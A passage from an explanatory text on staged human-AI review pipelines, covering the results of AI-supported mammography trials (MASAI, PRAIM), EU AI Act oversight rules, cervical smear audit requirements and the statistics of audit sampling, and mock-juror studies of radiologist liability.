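Many of these routing studies simulated their reviewers. Breast cancer screening is a harder test, because real radiologists read the images and years of follow-up show which women had cancer. One trial also randomized which women's images went through the staged pipeline.

### Double reading and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the programme studied in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the two readers work independently and a third settles disagreements, while in southern Sweden the second reader sees the first one's assessment. Either Swedish reader can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests.

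Double reading is an established standard to compare a staged pipeline against, and it takes a lot of work for what it adds. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings.

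Follow-up gives a measure of what the readers missed. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next round, or within two years if there is no next round. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening.

The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers miss. When researchers looked back at the earlier mammograms, only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs. Some of the others were probably invisible at the time. A missed slow-growing cancer may also go unnoticed until the next screening and so never count as an interval cancer. But a large randomized trial should have about equal numbers of fast-growing cancers in each group, so a clear difference in interval cancers would suggest a difference in the reading.

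### Routing by estimated risk

The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), used Transpara, a commercial product. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes an earlier version of the software, which scores each suspicious region, then gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10 based on the most suspicious one.

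The score estimates cancer risk, not how uncertain the software's output is. An obvious tumour should get a 10, although there is little doubt about it. The software may give a low score to a poor image with no suspicious region, even though the image contains little usable information.

The two ways of ranking still put most examinations in a similar order, because uncertainty rises with the probability of cancer up to 50%, and few examinations reach that level. In the first MASAI report, radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of the women with a score of 10 and in 27.8% of those the software placed in the top 1%.

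Routing by risk also sends second readings where they are likely to find more cancers. In the same report, single reading found 36 cancers among 36,815 women with scores of 1 to 9, while double reading found 208 among 2,875 women with a score of 10. If a second reader increased the number of cancers found by a tenth at every score, finding one more cancer would take about 10,000 second readings among women with the lower scores, but only about 150 among those with a score of 10.

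### How the MASAI trial worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomized 105,934 women at four screening sites. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure:

1. After a woman's mammogram, a computer assigned the examination at random to software-supported reading or to standard double reading. The woman and the radiographer did not know which.
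2. In the software group, Transpara scored the examination. Its maker had set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations should fall at each score.
3. One radiologist read each examination with a score of 1 to 9, and two read each one with a score of 10. In practice 7.2% of examinations scored 10.
4. The radiologists could see the score from the start. They first read the images without the software's marks, then switched on the marks, which circled suspicious areas. Only examinations with scores of 8 to 10 had marks.
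5. The software flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. The instructions were to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
6. As in standard reading, the radiologists made the final decision and could call a consensus meeting.

The radiologists knew which group they were reading for and rolled a die before each session to choose it. They recalled only 38.9% of the women the software had flagged as extra high risk, so they did not simply follow it.

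### Workload and detection

The table combines results from Hernström and colleagues with the trial's final results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With software | Standard double reading |
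|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The number of readings fell by 48,444, or 44%. The researchers did not measure the time saved, but at the rate of 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, it would be about 970 hours.

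Detection rose from 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%). The software group had 76 more detected cancers and only seven more false positives.

Detecting more cancers does not always help patients, because some would never have caused harm. The risk of such overdiagnosis is highest for low-grade in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In situ cancers made up 23 of the extra 76, but both groups had three cases of the lowest grade of the most common in situ type.

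### What non-inferiority means

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new procedure was not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin. Because the software would save so much work, the researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.2. The upper end of the confidence interval was 1.18, so the trial met its target.

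The whole interval would have to lie below 1 to show a reduction, but it runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The data are therefore consistent with a benefit, no difference or a modest harm. If the two procedures were equally good, chance would typically make the counts differ by about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93), and they differed by 11. Lund University's headline about fewer missed cancers is therefore stronger than the evidence.

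The trial also met its target only narrowly. With 84 interval cancers in the software group instead of 82, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.21, and the trial would have missed its target. A trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), which may seem to contradict this. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

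338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%, compared with 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the rise in sensitivity comes from the extra detected cancers. If the software group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%.

Counting both kinds, doctors found 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other. The groups were nearly the same size and women were assigned to them at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Some of the difference of 65 may be chance, but it is more than twice the typical chance variation of 28. The rest must be cancers that standard reading would have found later or never. The next screening round should find fewer cancers in the software group if the software mostly found cancers early, but the difference in total cancers will persist if it found many harmless ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*,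 notes that none of the three MASAI analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an outcome.

### Results by tumour size

Doctors classify an invasive tumour of up to 20 mm as T1 and a larger one as T2 or above. The table gives the MASAI results for both classes.

| Invasive cancers | With software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Detected at screening, up to 10 mm | 102 | 89 |
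| Detected at screening, 11 to 20 mm | 124 | 79 |
| Detected at screening, T2 or above | 44 | 48 |
| Interval cancers, T2 or above | 38 | 48 |

The software group had 21% fewer large interval cancers, which would fit with readers catching tumours earlier. But the numbers are small, and the approximate 95% interval for the ratio (0.52 to 1.21) includes no difference. Gommers and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. When large cancers found at screening are added, the totals are 82 with the software and 96 without, a difference that could also be due to chance.

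Doctors measure an interval cancer when they diagnose it, up to two years after the mammogram, so these figures can't give recall by tumour size as a detection benchmark does. A tumour that is 25 mm wide at diagnosis may have been 8 mm wide on the mammogram, or not visible at all. Large interval cancers do show how much harm late detection may do.

After a Danish programme introduced software, the share of detected tumours measuring 1 cm or less rose from 36.6% to 44.9%, according to a 2024 report by Lauritzen and colleagues in *Radiology*. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, lists 17% more cancers detected, 34% less reading and 32% fewer false positives, apparently from the same programme.

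A higher share of small tumours is encouraging when detection also rises, but the share alone is hard to interpret. It would rise if readers found more small tumours, but also if they began to miss large ones, and it can fall even when readers find more small tumours. In MASAI, readers detected 102 tumours up to 1 cm with the software and 89 without, but these made up 38% of invasive cancers with the software and 41% without, because the number of 11 to 20 mm tumours increased more. A programme should therefore publish the number of tumours of each size per 1,000 women screened.

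The Danish figures also compare two periods instead of two randomized groups, so changes in staff, equipment or the women attending could explain part of the rise. Because the share covers only detected tumours, it does not show whether women had fewer interval cancers.

### PRAIM: normal tags and a safety net

The German PRAIM study kept two readers for every examination, with software to support them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women at 12 sites, whose mammograms were read by 119 radiologists. Vara, which employs some of the study's authors, supplied the software.

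The software tagged examinations as normal if it rated them highly unsuspicious, which it did for 59% of examinations in the software group. It also had a "safety net" that checked radiologists' decisions on examinations it rated highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

The alert appeared for 2,233 examinations in the software group. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 cases and recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, and 12% of all the cancers detected in the group. The safety net probably added fewer than 204 detections, because the other reader might have found some of these cancers anyway.

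Radiologists also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal. A pipeline that accepted these examinations unread would have missed those cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that it would still have detected 16.7% more cancers than the control group and recalled 15.0% fewer women, but these figures were not observed in practice. The study also doesn't report interval cancers, so it doesn't show how many cancers both readers missed among the examinations tagged normal.

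PRAIM was not randomized. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and an examination counted in the software group if at least one of its readers had used the software. Radiologists used it more often for examinations tagged normal, so the two groups differed. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the software's prediction and for which radiologists read the examination, giving more weight to examinations that could easily have fallen into either group.

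| Per 1,000 women | With software | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The conclusions depend heavily on the adjustment, which raised the gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% and changed the recall rate from 16% higher to slightly lower. Further adjustment for age, breast density and other factors left the gain in detection at 17.6%, and a test with a made-up intervention correctly found almost no effect. These checks make the result more credible, but they can't rule out unrecorded differences.

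In situ cancers of the milk ducts accounted for more than half of the adjusted gain. Detection was 7.8% higher for invasive cancers (confidence interval −4.3% to 21.3%) and 9.0% lower for tumours above 20 mm (−29.2% to 17.0%). MASAI, which had fewer women but randomized them, therefore provides stronger evidence that software helps radiologists find more invasive cancers.

PRAIM measured reading times, which MASAI did not. The median was 16 seconds for an examination with a normal tag, 30 seconds for one without a tag or alert, and 99 seconds for one that set off the safety net. If work were measured by counting readings, all three would count equally. But the study has no times for the control group, and radiologists may read normal examinations quickly even without a tag, so the figures don't show how much time the tags saved.

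### Software as a second or third reader

Software can also read every examination independently, either as a third reader beside two radiologists or in place of one of them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) tested the first arrangement on 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the results from the software, Transpara. Any examination that Transpara scored 10 went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had judged it normal. The last row of the table is a calculation from the same data.

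| Readers | Cancers found | Sent to consensus | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| Two radiologists and software | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |
| One radiologist and software | about 110 | 1,848 | 704 |

The third reader detected ten more cancers but also led to 861 more consensus cases and 149 more recalls. Nine of the ten cancers were invasive, all of a subtype that tends to have a better prognosis. Replacing a radiologist would have kept about half of the gain and nearly halved the number of ordinary readings, but it would have led to 445 more consensus cases than double reading.

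The software also missed 13 cancers that a radiologist found. Four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. That is too few to show whether the software was worse than an average reader at finding that type, but it does show that a programme relying on the software alone could miss some aggressive cancers.

The 115 cancers are only those that at least one of the three readers found, so the readers together appear to have missed none. A cancer that all three missed would not appear in the study until it caused symptoms. The data therefore can't show how often the software and the radiologists miss the same cancers. Measuring that requires follow-up for interval cancers.

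Other studies changed what happens after the software flags an examination. Lehnen and colleagues describe one by Ng and colleagues, in which a single radiologist, rather than a consensus meeting, reviewed the flagged examinations that both readers had cleared. Detection was 7% higher than with double reading. A single reviewer takes less staff time than a meeting, but this arrangement lets one person dismiss a correct alert.

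A bolder design leaves some examinations without a human reader. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations made with a three-dimensional form of mammography. If radiologists had read only the examinations that the software rated high-risk, they would have had about 70% less to read and would have missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The MASAI trial provides no evidence for this design, because a radiologist read every examination.

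### The UK trial

In November 2026, a much larger trial began recruiting in the UK. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, nearly 700,000 women will take part over three years at 30 sites, starting in Cambridge. Two specialists currently check each woman's images. The trial, which has no results yet, will test whether one specialist is enough for most women.

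NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* names the trial as EDITH and cites a BBC report that it will test two approaches. In one, software grades the images before specialists see them, as in MASAI. In the other, it examines them afterwards, which is closer to PRAIM's safety net. Sian Taylor-Phillips, who led the reader fatigue studies described earlier, is also one of EDITH's leaders. She told LBC, in *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, that the team had tested four software systems for accuracy and would use them in the trial.

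Testing several products would address one of MASAI's main limits. The Swedish results apply to one version of one product, used with mammograms from one maker's machines. Radiologists at a single centre did all the readings, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience of breast imaging or screening. Less experienced readers might miss more cancers when they read alone, or be more likely to follow a wrong mark from the software. The programme also had a low recall rate of about 2%, compared with roughly 4% in PRAIM. Even so, Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using software in screening.

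### Separating routing from marking

In MASAI, the software determined how many radiologists read each examination, marked suspicious areas and showed readers the risk score. The routing clearly reduced the workload. Detection probably rose because of the marks and scores, since removing a second reader is unlikely to help find cancers, but the trial can't confirm this because it tested all these changes together.

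Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores to influence them. They expected radiologists to be more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert to cancer in women with high scores. This relies on prevalence affecting radiologists' judgement, and it carries some risk of automation bias. If the scores caused most of the gain, a programme that routed examinations in the same way but hid the scores might find fewer cancers.

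The way radiologists read scans may also have changed during the trial. Among the first 80,000 women, detection was 20% higher with the software. Subtracting those results from the final ones leaves about 13,000 women in each group, with 94 cancers detected with the software and 59 without, a difference of nearly 60%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the software and came to trust it more. The change is also small enough to be due to chance.

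A trial with four groups could separate the effects of routing and marking. MASAI had only two of the four.

| | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers for every examination | MASAI's control group | Not in MASAI |
| One reader for scores 1 to 9, two for score 10 | Not in MASAI | MASAI's software group |

Comparing the two columns would show how much marking increases cancer detection, and comparing the two rows would show how many more cancers are missed because of routing. Both comparisons would include every woman, so a trial of about MASAI's size could detect a 29% increase in cancers found because of marking. Testing whether marks help more when only one person reads the mammogram would require about four times as many women to detect an effect of the same size.

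The scores would need to stay hidden in all four groups, or the trial would need more groups to test them separately. A radiologist who sees a list labelled "single reading" knows that its examinations have lower scores, so the computer could mix all the examinations in one list and assign the second reading only after the first reader has finished.

A programme that already uses routing could find out with less effort what single reading misses by giving a second reading to a random audit sample of examinations with scores of 1 to 9. Any extra cancers would be found without a two-year wait. The sample would have to be large, because if a second reader finds one more cancer in every 10,000 such examinations, 100,000 extra readings would reveal only about ten.

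## Review rules and trust

A hospital, rescue service or border agency can rely on a staged pipeline without knowing how often it is wrong. Trust concerns what people accept, as when a patient accepts a result, an operator acts on an output without checking it, or a jury decides that a doctor took enough care. A pipeline is trustworthy for a task if its record of errors on that task supports relying on it.

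Suppose one drone team audits its accepted outputs for a year and finds that 2 in every 1,000 are wrong, but rescuers ignore the accepted outputs because no person looks at the images. A second team has an experienced operator review the doubtful boxes, and rescuers rely on her completely, although nobody has checked the outputs the detector accepted or the frames in which it found nothing. The first team's accepted outputs deserve more trust than they get. The second team's may be just as good, but the rescuers have no evidence of that.

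A review norm is a law, professional standard or custom about who must review which outputs, and for how long. Knowing about a norm can make people trust a pipeline more, but the norm makes the pipeline more trustworthy only if the review removes errors or someone uses the review to measure them.

### The argument from human review

A common defence of staged checking is that the pipeline can be trusted because a person reviews the doubtful outputs. The argument needs four premises:

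1. Most of the errors are among the outputs that go to the reviewer.
2. The reviewer can recognise and correct them.
3. She has the time, information and authority to do so.
4. Someone measures how many errors remain.

The first three multiply. Suppose 80% of the errors reach the reviewer, she can recognise 80% of those, and she has the time and authority to act on 80% of the ones she can recognise. Review then removes only about 51% of the errors.

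Confident errors and missed objects count against the first premise, because neither reaches the reviewer. A team can test the premise by labelling a sample and counting how many errors were accepted and how many went to review. The test works only if the sample comes from current conditions, because a benchmark result from another camera or season doesn't show where this pipeline's errors are. If too many errors were accepted, the team can change the routing rule. It can also design the pipeline to depend less on the premise, as in the MASAI trial, where a radiologist read every examination.

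The Serengeti experiment casts doubt on the second premise mainly where reviewers can't get more evidence. People in the experiment were right about only 58% of the routed photographs, but they had to answer from the photograph alone. A radiologist can compare a mammogram with earlier ones or call the woman back for more tests, and a rescuer can send the drone back. Such reviewers can often correct an error by getting better evidence, which is easier than settling a hard image by looking at it longer.

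Law can help human reviewers check a system's outputs. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires providers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret and override their outputs, stop the systems, and stay aware of automation bias. The article gives reviewers information and authority, but it sets no minimum time per case.

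In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy association IAPP, people who work with the Act say that oversight depends on the reviewer's training, authority and understanding of AI. The European Parliament and Council have since relaxed a related duty. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, replaces an obligation to ensure that staff understand AI with one to take measures to support their learning.

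The right to overrule software may also do little good if using it is risky. *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (Brown Daily Herald, 2023) reports that radiologists agreed with software more often when they knew its reading would stay in the patient's file. In those cases they made more false positives and more false negatives. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, pointed out that being right in a hundred disagreements does not protect a radiologist from the one recorded disagreement in which she was wrong.

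A hospital can reduce this pressure, for instance by having the radiologist record her own reading first. In its recommendations, the European Society of Breast Imaging advises that radiologists may overrule software without explaining why in their report (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). This protects their independence, but a hospital would need their reasons for disagreeing to learn who tends to be right. It could collect those reasons separately for audits.

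The fourth premise is the easiest to forget, because the pipeline runs without measurement. But only measurement can show whether the first three premises are true, and they can stop being true when the camera, the staff or the weather changes. For many pipelines, measuring doesn't take much work. Checking 300 accepted outputs at 30 seconds each takes two and a half hours.

### Green's objection

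In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He writes that most of the evidence indicates that people can't provide the protection against errors, bias and inflexibility that these rules expect of them. He also argues that because policymakers assume the oversight works, the rules create a false sense of security and make vendors and the policymakers themselves less accountable.

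The second flaw depends on the first. Green argues that an ineffective check does more harm than wasting time, because it affects the earlier decision to adopt a system. An agency that would have rejected an unreliable system adopts it because a person will be watching, so the rule makes a flawed system look legitimate. When the system fails, the person who was watching is the obvious one to blame.

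Green's evidence comes from government and other settings, and it does not show that human review always fails. In MASAI, radiologists found more cancers with software than without it, but establishing this took a trial of more than 100,000 women. Green objects to policies that assume effective oversight without such evidence, and MASAI supports that objection.

There are still good reasons to keep a person responsible. Someone has to explain a decision to the patient or suspect it affects, and software can't be questioned about its reasons the way a doctor can. A person can also notice when a case falls outside what the designers considered. And if no individual has to answer for the result, an organisation may more easily let errors continue.

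These reasons support making someone responsible, but not making the last reviewer responsible for everything. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 52 errors remained after review, and 40 of them had never reached the reviewer. She can reasonably be held responsible for the other 12 if she had enough time. The people who chose the routing rule and the staffing should answer for the 40, and a vendor should answer for performance that falls short of what it promised. This division holds people responsible for what they control and gives those who can change the pipeline a reason to measure it.

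Radiologists disagree about who should take legal responsibility when an AI system leads to a bad outcome. According to *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents to a European Society of Radiology survey expected it to be the radiologist, and another 41% favoured sharing it between the radiologist and the manufacturer.

### European advice on reading mammograms

Double reading is a long-standing professional standard, but the recommendation behind it is cautious. In the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019), the expert group "suggests" double reading over single reading for women without symptoms, with consensus or arbitration when the readers disagree. It labels the recommendation conditional and the certainty of the evidence moderate. A conditional recommendation leaves more room for local circumstances than a strong one, so a programme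 that replaces some second readings is not abandoning a settled rule.

An Italian panel, quoted in the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, suggests using AI to allocate each mammogram to single or double human reading for women at average risk. Ten scientific societies developed the panel's guidelines, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*, and Il Sole 24 Ore describes the suggestion as the first of its kind in Europe. A person still reads every examination, as in MASAI.

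The panel's advice covers both ordinary digital mammograms and tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Schiaffino and colleagues had found too little evidence to recommend AI for tomosynthesis, although they thought radiologists could use it as an aid. For ordinary mammograms, they wrote that AI could at least partly replace one of two readers, but that nobody yet knew the best way to introduce it. Their advice came out before MASAI's results on interval cancers.

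They therefore require programmes to monitor results such as recall, biopsy and cancer detection rates. None of these rates directly measures missed cancers. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women a year and detects 60 cancers. If it begins to miss six of those, detection falls to 54, but the yearly count typically varies by about eight through chance alone. A programme that monitors only these three rates could take years to notice the drop. Auditing singly read examinations, as suggested earlier, would help, as would follow-up for interval cancers.

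### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a more specific rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. Nobody using such a system may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. According to a recital to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. The two people may come from the same organisation or different ones, and one of them may be the system's operator.

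The rule requires two confirmations whether a match scores 0.99 or 0.60, so it is not a confidence cascade and doesn't depend on scores to find false matches. It can't catch missed matches, because if the system fails to recognise a missing child, there is no identification to confirm.

Requiring both reviewers to agree also affects the two kinds of error differently. Suppose a system reports 900 right matches and 100 wrong ones, and each reviewer confirms 95% of the right matches and 20% of the wrong ones.

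| Reviewers who must confirm | Right matches confirmed | Wrong matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 |
| One | 855 | 20 |
| Two, judging independently | 812 | 4 |
| Two, with correlated errors (0.5) on wrong matches | about 812 | 12 |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it, since two strangers who look alike will confuse most reviewers. A second reviewer who knows that a colleague has already said yes may add even less. The rule reduces false matches but also loses some correct ones. In southern Sweden's double reading, by contrast, either radiologist can send a case to a consensus meeting, which suits a programme where the main concern is missing a cancer. Article 14(5) suits decisions that could harm someone the system has wrongly identified.

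The article's requirement that two people verify a match does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refused entry, so the protection may be missing in some of the cases where an error would harm a person most. The requirement has no such exception in other fields, although the recital states that it should not impose an unnecessary burden.

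The rule does not apply yet. The Act originally set its start for 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including many medical devices, has until 2 August 2028 to meet the general oversight requirements.

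Under the text that the European Parliament and Council adopted, the rules apply to a system already in use before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private company could therefore install a system in November 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, avoid the two-person requirement for as long as it uses the system.

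### The 10% rule for cervical smears

A US rule on cervical smears covers negative results, which Article 14(5) leaves out. In a smear test, a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist examines cells from the cervix under a microscope. If the cytotechnologist sees nothing abnormal, the result is normally negative. The first stage here is a person, but the difficulty is the same as with a detector's accepted outputs, because nothing about a wrong negative attracts attention.

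That difficulty had become a public issue. The CDC, the US public health agency, describes legal action in some states and laboratories that closed because of deficiencies, including high proportions of false negatives.

Under the federal regulation reproduced by OMB.report, a laboratory must review slides from at least 10% of the cases its cytotechnologists judged negative. The reviewer must be a supervisor or a cytotechnologist with specified experience. The laboratory must select cases at random from its whole caseload and also include patients with an above-average probability of disease, such as women with a recent abnormal smear. PathologyOutlines lists the same minimum among the accreditation requirements of the College of American Pathologists, and adds that the review happens before the laboratory issues the result, so the laboratory can correct an error before a woman is falsely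 reassured.

Under US inspection guidance, these reviews count towards the reviewer's workload limit, so a laboratory can't add them to a full day's work. The norm therefore covers who must review what and, indirectly, how long they spend on it.

Random and targeted reviews serve different purposes. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 negative cases and enough staff to review 1,000 of them. Of the 1,000 cases from high-risk women, 3% are wrong, compared with 0.2% of the other 9,000, which makes 48 wrong negatives in all. Assume that the reviewers recognise every error they see.

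| Cases reviewed | Errors found | Error rate in the sample | True overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen at random | about 5 | 0.48% | 0.48% |
| All 1,000 high-risk cases | 30 | 3.0% | 0.48% |
| 500 high-risk and 500 others | about 16 | 1.6% | 0.48% |

Reviewing the high-risk cases corrects six times as many errors as reviewing a random sample, but the result doesn't show how often the laboratory errs on the rest. If the laboratory pools a mixed sample, like the one the regulation requires, the overall error rate it calculates is more than three times too high. The laboratory can avoid this by recording the two groups separately and weighting each group's error rate by its share of the caseload, which gives 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.48%.

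Real figures vary even more with the choice of slides. One laboratory in a CDC table of rescreening studies reviewed 3,962 smears in a year, some chosen at random and some from high-risk patients, and found errors in 0.28%, or about 11 smears. In another study, researchers rechecked 123 smears from 20 women who had each had at least three negative results before a diagnosis. Between 23% and 67% of those smears should not have been reported as negative, depending on which findings the researchers counted.

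Both results can be true of the same laboratory, because the first is the share of negative results that are wrong and the second is the share of sick women's results that are wrong. If 9,900 of 10,000 women get a negative result and 30 of these results are wrong, the error rate among negatives is 0.3%. But if the laboratory also correctly identified 70 abnormal smears, it missed 30 out of 100. When a target is rare, the error rate among accepted outputs can be very low even though the pipeline misses many targets.

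### What an audit sample can show

The regulation specifies a percentage, but what an audit can show depends mainly on the number of outputs in it. Suppose a team checks 300 randomly chosen accepted outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

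After finding no errors in a sample of 300 accepted outputs, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its accepted outputs are wrong. For a sample of *n* outputs with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3/*n*. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Reviewing 10% of negative cases gives large organisations much tighter bounds on the error rate than small ones. A laboratory with 1,000 negative cases reviews 100, and if it finds no errors, the bound is 3%. One with 100,000 cases reviews 10,000, and the same result gives a bound of 0.03%. To measure its error rate, the small laboratory should therefore review a larger share. Even a low bound may allow many errors. With 100,000 accepted outputs, a bound of 1% allows up to 1,000.

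The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she recognises only 60%, a clean sample of 300 puts the rate of errors she would recognise below 1%, but the true error rate could be as high as 1.7%. In a smear review, she may know that a colleague has called every slide negative, which can make her less likely to look for abnormalities. Mixing in slides with known abnormalities, as suggested earlier for audits, would show how many she finds.

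Rare and small objects need their own samples. If 2% of the accepted outputs are small objects, a random sample of 300 contains about six of them. If all six are correct, the upper bound on their error rate is still 39%, so the pipeline could be wrong about more than a third of its small objects and still pass. To lower that bound to 1%, the team needs 300 small objects. It could audit 15,000 random outputs to find them, or draw 300 directly from the small objects and report them separately.

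Missed objects are harder to audit because there are no boxes to sample. Suppose one frame in 200 shows a person and the detector finds nobody. A random audit of 300 frames would still have a 22% chance of finding no misses, because none of the frames would contain a person. The team can instead test on frames in which it knows where people are, for instance from a search exercise with volunteers. If the detector finds all 300 people in such a test, its miss rate in those conditions is probably below 1%. The frames should match the terrain, light and altitude of real searches, and the team should repeat the test when any of these change.

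### What mock jurors punish

In most experiments on trust, researchers study how people judge a doctor after something has gone wrong. Real malpractice cases take years and often end in private settlements, so researchers ask members of the public to act as mock jurors who read and decide an invented case.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one such experiment, in which more than 1,300 participants considered two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist used AI, whether the AI found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate.

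A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, used the brain-bleed case with 282 participants. In both versions, software correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. The study's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, gives the exact counts. The table combines the results for the brain bleed.

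| Version of the case | Year | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI mentioned | 2025 | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 2025 | 50% |
| AI also missed it, error rate given | 2025 | one third |
| AI found the bleed | 2025 | nearly 75% |
| AI found it, radiologist read once, after seeing the flag | 2026 | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| AI found it, radiologist read before and after seeing the flag | 2026 | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

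Jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the software had correctly flagged than for missing it with no software. Reading the scan twice removed most of that penalty. In the 2026 comparison, the share of jurors siding with the patient was 22 percentage points higher after one reading than after two (95% interval about 11 to 33). According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were almost 50% more likely to side with the patient after one reading, but the counts give 41%.

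With a second reading, the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion and the patient suffered the same harm, yet participants considered her much less blameworthy. Their judgment was reasonable because, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), they had instructions to judge whether she used the care that radiologists ordinarily use, and someone who looks twice has taken more care. The experiment shows that reading twice earns trust, but it provides no evidence that reading twice prevents errors. It also doesn't show whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the software misses the abnormality too.

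Jurors in the 2025 study received the software's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong. As with the smears, this rate can be low for a rare condition even if the software misses many cases. Jurors who hear only this rate may think the software is far better than it is, and conclude that a bleed it missed must have been nearly impossible to see. A court would learn more if it also heard what share of bleeds the software misses.

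A second check is useful only if the reviewer is free to disagree, so the penalty for disagreement matters in a staged pipeline. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts. Each rejection could become evidence against the radiologist if the woman later turned out to have cancer.

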